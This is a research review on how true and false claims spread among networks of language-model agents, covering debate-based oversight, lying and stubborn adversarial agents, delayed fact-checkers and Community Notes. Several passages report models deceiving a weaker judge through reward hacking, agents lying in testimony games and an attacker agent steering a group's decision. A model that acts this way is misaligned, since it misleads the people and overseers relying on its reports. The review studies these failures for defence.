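Yu and colleagues planted only false claims, so their results cannot show whether false claims have an advantage over true ones. The claims were also about things that do not exist, so the agents had little knowledge to check them against. An agent that accepts an article about an invented Xiaomi wristband might just as readily accept one about a real wristband released after the agent was trained.

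The models rarely accepted the claims when the researchers asked directly, but this doesn't prove that they recognized the claims as false. The models had never encountered the invented things, and the researchers had already dropped from the first pool any claims that a small Qwen model accepted without evidence. The models might have accepted obscure true claims just as rarely.

The researchers also did not test the defences on true claims. If a mistaken notice from the platform can suppress a true claim as effectively as a correct notice suppresses a false one, the value of these notices depends on how often the platform makes mistakes.

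A few studies include both true and false claims, and their results conflict. *OASIS* (2024) had the same account post true and false versions of four news stories to a simulated network of one million agents. On all four topics, more of the agents' later posts resembled the false version. The researchers measured resemblance by shared wording, so a post debunking the false story could count as resembling it. The test also covered only four stories, and the agents ran on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. The MOSAIC simulation instead found more engagement with true news, but neither engagement nor shared wording shows that agents accepted a claim.

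Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, came closer to a fair contest. Thirty agents discussed eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported. For each claim, one campaigning agent argued in favour and another against, and each could deliver 250 messages. A separate model scored the agents' written opinions from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance). Even without any campaign, the average score fell by 0.15 for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 for the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality.

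With campaigns, opinion again moved towards the evidence, but partly because the campaigning agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, would not argue against it. Of the messages meant to blame the MMR vaccine for autism, 97% argued the opposite. The claim that approved genetically modified foods pose distinctive health risks, which Nasim and Fay class as mostly false, is a better test because both sides argued their assigned positions in at least 76% of messages. The campaign for that claim still did not raise acceptance above its level without a campaign. This is some evidence that true claims have an advantage, though it comes from one claim on a subject well covered in language models' training data.

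Repetition may erode that kind of advantage. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models a series of short news feeds that all contained the same statement, then asked for truth ratings on a seven-point scale. Three of the models rated repeated statements higher than new ones, but GPT-5-nano did not. In those three, the increase was largest for statements that the model rated low when they were new. So if a model's first impression is usually right, repetition helps false claims more than true ones, although part of the difference may be because statements near the top of the scale have less room to rise.

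Connections between agents seem to amplify true and false claims alike. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) tracked how correct and hallucinated answers to 50 questions spread through networks the agents had formed themselves. Both spread further when they started from well-connected agents. Over five rounds, correct answers became more common when reliable agents held the central positions, and hallucinations became more common when unreliable agents did.

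Agents probably favour claims that fit what their models already know. This would help true claims about well-documented subjects such as vaccines, make no difference to those about new products and recent events, and hurt those that sound unlikely. Researchers could settle this by pairing each invented product or event with a real one that sounds equally plausible and appeared after the models' training. They would give both the same advocate, the same number of articles and the same defences, then compare how many agents accept each.

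## Does argument between agents favour the truth?

People have long hoped that truth wins arguments because it is easier to defend. A true claim fits the rest of the evidence. Someone defending a false one has to explain away each fact that conflicts with it, and the explanations may conflict with one another. If so, questioning gives true claims an advantage even in a network that doesn't reward honesty.

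Argument can favour the truth because some false claims are hard to defend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 argue with people for assigned answers, some right and some wrong. One puzzle asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When the model had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations, presumably because a starter at half that size on day 5 would reach its day-10 size on day 6. But the model never gave up on 11 of the 30 questions, so many falsehoods are easier to defend than this one.

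### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI systems by having two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. Software marked quotations that matched the text, and judges were told to trust only those. Without help, model judges picked the right one of two answers 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. A lone adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, raised them only to 54% and 78%.

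More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. A likely reason is that an opponent can quote the passage that an adviser would rather leave out.

Some of the gain must have come from the quotations, which the judge could not otherwise see. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The judge still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when answering alone.

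*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model answered a programming or logic problem, a copy of it criticized the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections, for instance by working through an input on which the code would fail. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single objection that the judge could test.

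A debater can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. The stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Training a critic alongside it kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit its objections to 150 words.

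Debate may improve people's judgments more than those of weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the technology in general. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear gain but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges that had not been given a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, most others did not change significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

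### Do true claims persuade more?

An agent in a marketplace or on a social network often hears only one side of an argument. Jones and colleagues tested that situation with human listeners. People answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with an adviser. When the adviser was a model that disagreed with them, and its past accuracy gave no clue to whether it was right, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the false one.

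The advantage of true claims depended on how confident people were beforehand. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. It came mostly from people who were confidently right and did not change their minds. But confidence is an unreliable defence, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The advantage also depended on conversation. In one experiment, advisers that named an answer without arguing for it persuaded people 25% of the time when the answer was true and 32% when it was false.

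Arguing for the truth may give skilled persuaders less of an advantage. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap was 32 percentage points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, though that difference could be chance. These advisers had no opponent, so the results are compatible with the finding that better debaters helped judges. Khan and colleagues' lone advisers also did more harm as they became more persuasive.

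It is also hard to read these figures as an advantage for truth because a model that argues for a true answer is usually arguing for the answer it would give if simply asked. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on subjective questions with no correct answer, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. Where a model is mistaken, the same tendency would help the false claim. However, the human advisers were about as persuasive for true answers they had originally got wrong (57%) as for those they had got right (55%), so at least some of the advantage seems to come from the truth itself.

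Results are similarly mixed when models are the listeners. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones under every kind of rebuttal. But a casual, assertive rebuttal changed their answers 84.5% of the time, whether those answers were correct or incorrect.

### Honest groups with false information

Most teams of agents have no judge or assigned sides. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in such teams when no agent means to deceive but some have read something false. For each question, the researchers had a language model write a passage pointing to a wrong answer, then gave it to some agents as extra information. The questions covered commonsense puzzles, moral judgments and facts that take several steps to work out. The agents ran on the open models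 Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

A false passage lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant or empty text usually lowered it by at most 6 points, so the false content caused the larger drops.

The researchers then had groups of three agents debate for up to five turns. To isolate the effect of talking, they compared each group with three copies of the model that had seen the same passages but answered separately and took a majority vote. When nobody had a false passage, debating and voting were about equally accurate. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote, and on moral judgments it was 7 to 12 points worse. Two uninformed agents can outvote a misinformed one, but in a debate the misinformed agent has a chance to persuade them first.

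Discussion did help when two or all three agents were misinformed. It beat the separate vote in most of these cases, by up to 24 points when the group settled the matter by voting. The separate vote mostly confirmed the error that most agents shared, but agents in discussion sometimes recovered the right answer. Even so, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

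Becker and colleagues found that uninformed agents were no more likely to give way when they disagreed with a misinformed agent than when they disagreed with each other. The false answer spread because misinformed agents disagreed with the others more often. Speaking order also mattered. In groups with one misinformed agent, others took up its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0 to 17% when it spoke first.

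True passages seem to have spread better than false ones. On the commonsense puzzles, giving one agent a true passage brought 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25 to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, where GLM-4.7-Flash showed none. This is one of the few direct comparisons between true and false information among agents, but the models could often answer the questions from their own knowledge.

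A warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points in voting groups where every agent had the false passage, and it did not significantly lower scores when the passage was true. The reminder that Yu and colleagues gave their agents helped much less, perhaps because a model that disregards an article about an invented product has no other information about that product.

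### When each agent knows only part of the story

Agents often need one another because no single agent has all the facts. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, wrote 120 stories in which no character has all the facts. In one, someone moves a turnip from a green pantry to a blue box, someone else moves it to a green bottle, and a third person returns it to the pantry. Hannah sees the last two moves, Lucas sees only the last one, and three other characters know about the beginning or the middle. Five agents running on the same model each played a character, exchanged testimony, and then held three rounds of discussion about where the object had ended up. The researchers used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

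When all the agents were honest, at least three of the four agents other than Hannah's named the right place in 72.5% of runs. When the agent in Hannah's position lied, this fell to 14.2%. About half of the failures ended with a majority for the false location and half with no agreement. Grok-4.5 did best in the honest groups and worst in the groups with a liar, so a model that is good at pooling honest reports is not necessarily good at spotting dishonest ones.

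In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move. Hannah might say that the turnip was moved back to the bottle after Lucas saw it reach the pantry. This need not contradict anything Lucas saw, and an agent that trusted both of them would conclude that the turnip was in the bottle. Questioning can expose a lie only if the lie conflicts with something someone else knows. In the tests on GPT-5.5, invented moves did the most damage. Groups recovered more often when the liar passed off an old report as a new one.

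The three rounds of discussion mostly moved each group further in the direction it already leaned after the first exchange of testimony. They raised the share of runs with a correct majority by 10.8 percentage points in the honest groups, and the share with a false majority by 15.8 points in groups with a liar.

False testimony also continued to mislead the honest agents after the agent that gave it had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, Hannah's agent left before the discussion began. When it left without testifying, the others still found the right place in 93 of the 120 stories (77.5%), so they had enough evidence without it. When it gave false testimony before leaving, their success rate fell to about 31%. Honest agents kept repeating the testimony and building on it, even though this experiment, unlike Yu and colleagues', had no stored articles to preserve it.

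Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had no evidence of their own but questioned the others after each round. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer. The observers made the group less certain without helping it tell which account was true.

### Counting one source three times

Groups also go wrong when agents treat repeated opinions as separate evidence. Suppose five agents are asked whether a small hotel has closed. Three read the same travel blog, which reports that it has. The fourth checks the hotel's booking page and the fifth checks a local newspaper, and both indicate that it is open. Assume that closed and open were equally likely beforehand, and that each of the three sources is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

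A source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. An agent that counts opinions finds three for "closed" and two for "open":

Odds of closed = (7/3)³ ÷ (7/3)² = 7/3, a probability of 70%.

But there is only one source for "closed" and there are two for "open":

Odds of closed = (7/3) ÷ (7/3)² = 3/7, a probability of 30%.

The other two reports from the blog's readers are evidence only of what the blog says. If the fourth agent now gives in to the apparent majority, an agent that counts opinions sees four against one and puts the probability at 93%. Once the fifth gives in too, its estimate rises to nearly 99%, although nobody has learned anything new about the hotel.

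The same mistake wastes much of the benefit of having several agents. If five agents each consulted a separate source that was right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 84% of the time. If three of them rely on the blog, the majority always follows the blog and is no more accurate than a single agent. Counting the blog once and taking a majority of the three sources would raise accuracy from 70% to 78%.

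Language models make this mistake, as the agent that accepted Project Bindweed did. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites studies in which models recognized signs of shared origin or poor reliability but did not always use them. Agents can also share an error without sharing a source. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models from the same provider tend to make the same mistakes, even when their designs differ, and uses it to justify discounting the votes of similar agents.

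Discussion can then remove whatever independence the agents had. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved accuracy only to a limited extent and made groups agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often. Over successive rounds, three agents became equivalent to fewer independent voters.

Carro and colleagues saw this conformity in panels of three model judges that discussed a debate after reading it. When all three ran on Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. In panels free to disagree, lone judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time.

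Panels did better when they mixed different models and gave each judge a different persona. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues found no such improvement in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diversity therefore seems to matter more than panel size, since going from three judges to seven did not by itself raise accuracy.

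### What makes scrutiny work

Argument favours the truth when a listener can check what someone says, or when the group has information from sources that do not share the same error. One good check can make up for a lack of independence. If an agent phones the hotel and someone at the front desk takes a booking for tonight, it no longer matters how many agents have read the blog. Independent information is weaker without a check. Lucas truthfully reported what he had seen, but nobody could test whether the turnip had moved again since.

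Both were missing for the invented wristband, so more discussion among the agents could only have made them more confident. Someone would have had to check a source the promoter could not influence, such as the manufacturer's catalogue, to find out that the wristband did not exist.

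## Can network layout and the timing of checks favour the truth?

An agent that can check a claim helps the others only if they hear from it before they act on the claim. The operator of a team usually decides which agents hear from each other and how often a checker replies, and can change both without knowing which claims are true. But the links that carry corrections also carry mistakes, and a late correction can itself do harm.

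### Agents that switch between truth and error

Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang's *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (2025) models a network in which every agent tries to answer the same question. An agent is truthful if its current answer is right, hallucinating if it is wrong, and undecided if it answers that it doesn't know. It may change state after seeing its neighbours' latest answers. Tracking every combination of 100 agents' states would be infeasible, so the model follows only the share of agents in each state and treats an agent's neighbours as random draws from the network. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation.

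The idea is easiest to see with two states, truthful and hallucinating, and the same number of neighbours for every agent. Let h be the share of agents that hallucinate. It changes according to

dh/dt = (1 − h) × C(h) − h × R(h)

C(h) is the rate at which truthful agents switch to a wrong answer, and R(h) is the rate at which hallucinating agents recover. Each rate is averaged over the number of hallucinating neighbours an agent might have, which depends on h. The full model has a separate equation for each number of neighbours and gives more weight to agents with many listeners.

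The all-truthful state, h = 0, is stable if a few wrong answers die out. Jain and colleagues derive this stability from three conditions: a truthful agent whose neighbours are all truthful never changes its answer; a wrong or undecided agent whose neighbours are almost all truthful has some chance of moving to the truth; and when wrong agents are rare, few links lead to them.

These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose each agent has n neighbours. When h is small, a truthful agent has one hallucinating neighbour with a probability of about n × h. If such a neighbour converts it at rate c, the wrong answer gains n × c × h. If hallucinating agents surrounded by truthful ones recover at rate r, it loses r × h. The published proof treats the gain as negligible, but gain and loss are both proportional to h, so the all-truthful state is stable only if

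n × c < r

Wrong answers spread when the reproduction number, n × c / r, is above 1, and die out when it is below 1. Here n is the number of neighbours each system has, c is the rate at which a wrong neighbour passes on its answer, and r is the recovery rate. With ten neighbours and a recovery rate of 0.5, wrong answers die out if c is 0.04, which gives a reproduction number of 0.8, and spread if c is 0.06, which gives 1.2. Extra neighbours raise n, though each neighbour then probably has less influence, which lowers c.

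Jain and colleagues tried the idea on 100 agents running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Each agent held one paragraph of a document, and 30% had a paragraph with the answer. From time to time the agents graded their neighbours' answers, and a controller added links to agents with high grades and cut links to those with low ones. The network settled with about 90% of agents truthful and 10% hallucinating. Truthful agents with only truthful neighbours still switched to a wrong answer up to 2% of the time, so the first condition did not quite hold and some error always remained.

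In a follow-up, *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2026), the same researchers ask when the starting point matters. They prove that a two-state network ends at the same level of truth from any start if

S / (4m) < 1

S is the steepest response of an agent's preference for the right answer (measured in log-odds) to the share of its neighbours that are truthful, and m is the minimum of the sum of the two switching rates. The condition holds when agents follow their neighbours only mildly. If they follow more steeply, the network may have two stable states, one in which most agents are right and one in which most are wrong, and an early lead can decide which one it reaches.

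### Who sits at the hub

The follow-up also tests what happens when some agents have many more listeners than others. Again, 35% of the 100 agents received a document with the right answer, and the rest drew theirs at random. In chains, trees and networks with a few large hubs, giving correct documents to the most influential agents raised the final share of truthful agents, while giving them to marginal agents changed little. Putting a stronger model in the central positions also helped. When the researchers placed the documents at random, results varied more in networks with hubs than in chains and trees, presumably because the outcome depended on which document a hub received.

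Agents can also create hubs themselves. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, the July 2026 study in which right and wrong answers both spread further from well-connected agents, started its networks with four unconnected agents. In each exchange, one agent wrote a message to persuade another to connect, and the receiver decided how strong the link should be. Agents that were already prominent attracted more links, partly because the protocol offered them as partners more often. Stronger models usually became the hubs, but under some role instructions weaker ones did. Increasing prominent agents' advantage in attracting links made the network more accurate when the hubs were stronger models, while reducing it improved accuracy when they were weaker ones.

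In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five network layouts. Each network had six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, one of which argued for wrong answers. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the five honest agents before they exchanged messages and after ten rounds.

| Layout | True-or-false facts | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
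| Ring | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star (one hub) | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Every pair linked | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

On factual statements, accuracy in the star fell by 28 percentage points, or 29.7% of its starting level. *NetSafe* concludes that highly connected groups are more vulnerable, but its figures only partly support this. The fully linked group had the most links, yet it lost less accuracy on factual statements than the ring, the tree or the star. Routing everything through one agent seems to have been worse than having many links. On maths problems, all five layouts ended within three points of one another.

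### One agent that never gives way

A dishonest agent can take over a group without hacking anything. In idw's September 2026 press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, the researcher Samira Abedini describes a network in which agents from several companies work together and one company sets its agent to steer the decision in that company's favour. The agent sends only ordinary messages but never changes its position.

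Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such groups with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for people. Each round, an agent forms its new opinion as follows:

new opinion = γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × neighbours' opinions]

Here γ is how strongly the agent holds to the view it had before any discussion, and α is how strongly it holds to its current view. The last term is an average over its neighbours, weighted by how much the agent trusts each one.

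If the honest agents have no attachment to their first opinions (γ = 0) and one agent never changes its opinion, every agent connected to it eventually adopts that opinion. The layout then affects only how long this takes.

If the honest agents do have some attachment, each settles on a mixture, with weight ψ on its neighbours' settled opinions and 1 − ψ on its own first opinion:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

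An attacker at the hub of a star is the only agent the others hear, so each of them ends up giving the attacker's view a weight of ψ. The attacker's share of the average opinion across all N agents, itself included, is therefore 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N. Abedini and colleagues derive similar formulas for the other positions and prove that the hub is always the strongest position for an attacker and the edge of a star is always the weakest. The next table applies their formulas to six agents, assuming that listeners with other neighbours give the attacker a fifth of their attention.

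| Weight on neighbours (ψ) | Attacker at the hub | Every pair linked | Attacker at the edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 18% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 70% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Layout matters most for the agents in the middle of the table, which have views of their own but also listen to others. It matters less for agents that hardly listen, because they resist false claims in almost any layout, and for agents with no views of their own, because they are misled in every layout.

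In experiments with six language models, Abedini and colleagues measured how often an attacker led honest agents to a wrong answer on questions that the same group got right without an attacker. The attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the hub, 33% when every pair of agents was linked, and 24% from the edge. The agents did not know the formula, but when fitted to the first seven rounds of a discussion, it explained between 77% and 97% of the variation in the last three, depending on the model and the task.

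Adding honest agents dilutes the attacker's influence, but much less when the attacker is at the hub of a star. According to the formulas, with ψ at 0.5 and twenty agents instead of six, the attacker accounts for 10% of the average opinion when every pair is linked, 7% when it is at the edge of a star and 53% when it is at the hub. In *NetSafe*, adding honest agents to a star under attack even lowered accuracy, from 75.0% to 71.1%. Lowering trust in an attacker at the hub also fails, because the other agents have no other source. They need a second one or firmer knowledge of their own.

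However, agents that hold on to their first opinions are harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. A mistaken agent that won't change its opinion can distort the result as much as a malicious one.

### Why layout sometimes hardly matters

In the experiment with the invented wristband, agents accepted false claims about equally often in all three layouts, which seems to contradict these results. Under the stubborn-agent model, though, layout can make little difference at either end of the table. *NetSafe*'s maths problems may belong at the top, since an agent can redo a calculation instead of relying on its neighbours.

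In the test with conversation alone, only a minority of agents were persuaded, so they did not simply give in to a persistent neighbour. That is a reason not to place the wristband at the bottom, even though the agents knew nothing about it. The shared web is a better explanation, because every agent could search it whatever its position. It was in effect the same hub in all three layouts, and the fabricator could publish there. Repeating the comparison without search would show whether the message links matter on their own.

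The results are therefore compatible. Layout matters for claims that travel mainly by message, among agents that have some knowledge of the subject but can be persuaded to abandon it. These results don't show that any layout favours the truth. *NetSafe*'s chain protected agents from a liar, but a chain would also slow the spread of a true warning, and correct documents at the far end of Jain and colleagues' chains helped little.

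### Corrections that arrive late

A checker needs time to read a claim, find evidence and reply. In that time the agents may change their minds, and the correction will then apply to an opinion they no longer hold.

Take a single numerical error first. An agent's estimate of a price is off by x, and a checker pushes it back in proportion to the error it saw d hours ago:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − d)

The constant k is the strength of the correction. The error fades smoothly when there is no delay. A delay makes the agent keep lowering its estimate after it has reached the right price, because the checker's latest comments still refer to the old, higher figure. The estimate ends up too low, and the next corrections may push it too high again.

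The limit is the point where these swings neither grow nor fade. Suppose the error follows such a swing, x = sin(ωt). Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt). The right-hand side of the equation is −k sin(ωt − ωd), which becomes k cos(ωt) when ωd = π/2, meaning that the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The two sides are then equal if ω = k, so the limit is

k × d = π/2, or about 1.57

A checker with a strength of 0.5 per hour can be up to about three hours late and the error will still settle. If the delay is longer, its corrections make things worse, because the error swings more and more widely.

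Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a paper from June that its author revised in September, extends this to a network whose agents talk in rounds. Some agents have verified evidence and always hold the right answer. Each of the others moves towards its neighbours, while a checker pushes it towards the truth on the basis of its error δ rounds earlier:

e(t+1) = e(t) − ηL e(t) − ηκ e(t − δ) + ηg

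Here e lists the errors of the agents without verified evidence, and the matrix L describes who influences whom. η is the step size, κ is the strength of checking, and g is a constant pull from faulty agents.

If influence between agents is mutual, the errors split into independent patterns. In one pattern all the estimates may be too high, while in another one half of the network is too high and the other half too low. Leaving aside the constant part caused by g, each pattern follows its own rule:

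x(t+1) = a × x(t) − β × x(t − δ)

The factor a is what remains of the pattern after a round of conversation alone, and β = ηκ is the fraction of the old error that the checker subtracts. For values of a between 0 and 1, the patterns that conversation reduces most slowly tolerate the least checking. As a approaches 1, the errors settle only if

β < 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

This gives a limit of 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two rounds, 0.445 for three and 0.285 for five. For long delays it approaches the rule for a single error, with β in place of k and δ + ½ in place of d.

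Suppose an estimate starts 40 dollars too high and the checker corrects it each round using the error from two rounds earlier. If the checker subtracts 30% of that earlier error, the estimate falls to about 10 dollars too low and then settles toward the true value. If it subtracts 70%, the estimate is 52 dollars too low after four rounds and 62 dollars too high after nine.

A slow checker therefore has to make weak corrections to keep the network stable. But in this model, constant pull from faulty agents leaves a lasting error even in a stable network, and weaker checking makes that error larger. Faster checks help with both problems. Links to agents that hold verified answers also help, since they lower a and shrink the lasting error. With a at 0.5, for example, the limit on checking strength for a delay of two rounds rises from 0.618 to 0.78. If messages between agents are as late as the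 checks, the pull from the messages adds to the pull from the checks, and the sum has to stay below the limit.

Language models can reproduce these swings, at least when the correction rule is built into the task. Itkin had a program compute delayed corrections for numerical questions and told agents to follow them. The corrections subtracted half of the error, well above the limit of 0.285, after a delay of five rounds. Estimates swung between too high and too low in at least 96% of runs for five of the six models and in 58% for the sixth. With no delay, this almost never happened.

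Evidence from ordinary fact-checking is much weaker. Itkin also had three agents answer 400 factual questions alongside four peers that always gave wrong answers, with a checker that responded either immediately or five rounds late. On one set of questions, 11.8% of the later answers were wrong with immediate checks and 11.1% with late ones. On the other set, 7.8% were wrong in both cases. Itkin could not establish whether delay made wrong answers fluctuate more, mainly because agents often declined to answer.

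The first version of the paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), went further and claimed that checking against facts eliminates the swings, because an agent that reaches the truth stays there. The revision drops this claim and shows that errors that cannot go below zero may still rise and fall in cycles if something keeps adding new ones. For a yes-or-no claim, such as whether a wristband exists, the more certain harm from delay is that more agents hear the claim before the correction arrives.

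### Where to put the checkers

In the stubborn-agent model, a checker that never gives up a verified answer behaves just like an attacker that never gives up a false one. Both are therefore most effective at the hub of a star network. If an operator puts an agent with a false answer there, the error gets the same advantage.

The best places for checkers are less obvious in a network of several clusters. Itkin proposes adding checkers one at a time, each time choosing the place that most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances push the agents' opinions from the truth. The measure depends on the whole network, because a second checker next to the first adds little. This method always achieves at least 63% of the largest reduction possible with the same number of checkers.

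Itkin compared this method with simpler ones in a simulated network of three groups of five agents. Each agent was linked to everyone in its group, and single links joined the groups in a row. Eight checkers chosen by Itkin's method cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5 on average, and choosing the agents with the most links cut it only to 2.9. The agents with the most links are those that join the groups, so picking them first puts checkers next to each other. Itkin's method put one of its first three checkers in each group.

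Itkin has not tried the method with language models. The measure also ignores delays, and a placement that scores better on it can leave a larger error when faulty agents pull steadily in one direction. The gap between 2.3 and 2.5 is small too, but more than half of the fifteen agents were checkers, so even random placement was likely to put some in every group. An operator who can use only one or two checkers would probably gain more from placing them well.

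## Do corrections, labels and rewards for accuracy let true claims catch up?

On the social network X, volunteers rather than an operator choose which posts to correct, and other volunteers rate the corrections to decide whether the public sees them. This system, Community Notes, began as a pilot in 2021 and launched officially in October 2022. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the ranking code, so researchers can measure how much a correction slows the spread of a false claim and how late it usually comes.

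### How a note gets shown

A contributor writes a short note with sources on a post that seems misleading. Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so the ranking favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula, which treats each rating as a sum:

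predicted rating = m + g + h + v × w

Here m is a baseline for all ratings, g is how generous this rater usually is, and h is the note's helpfulness. The terms v and w place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the program works out from past ratings. On X this scale closely matches left and right in politics. If only raters on the right like a note, v × w accounts for their ratings and h stays low. If both sides like it, v × w can't account for the ratings, so h rises. X shows the note once h reaches 0.40, provided w is between −0.5 and 0.5 and the note passes some further checks.

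The program also pulls h towards zero, and the pull matters most when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness:

h = a × k/(k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and a is the average amount by which they exceed what the raters' habits and viewpoints predict. A note with a = 0.6 scores 0.32 after ten ratings and stays hidden. It needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

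This stops a few friends from voting a bad note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 hidden notes that met the other main conditions and fell short only on h. A third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. But among the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

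### What a note does to a post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of these with a combination of posts whose notes stayed hidden, weighted to match its views, likes and reposts until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison.

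Counted over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only 11.6%. If losing 46.1% of the later reposts means losing 11.6% of all reposts, the later ones made up about a quarter of the total (11.6 ÷ 46.1 = 0.25). The other three quarters came before the note. Faster notes did much better:

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
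| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ from the rest in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. Still, a late note can do little about reposts that have already happened. Laprevotte reports that X shows only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

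Notes also change the shape of a post's spread. True and false cascades of the same size look alike, but Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with notes had shorter chains of reposts than comparison posts that grew by the same amount. The note seems to have influenced people who saw the post through a chain of strangers more than it influenced the poster's own followers. Notes therefore make people less willing to repeat misleading posts in particular, which slowing down all long chains can't do.

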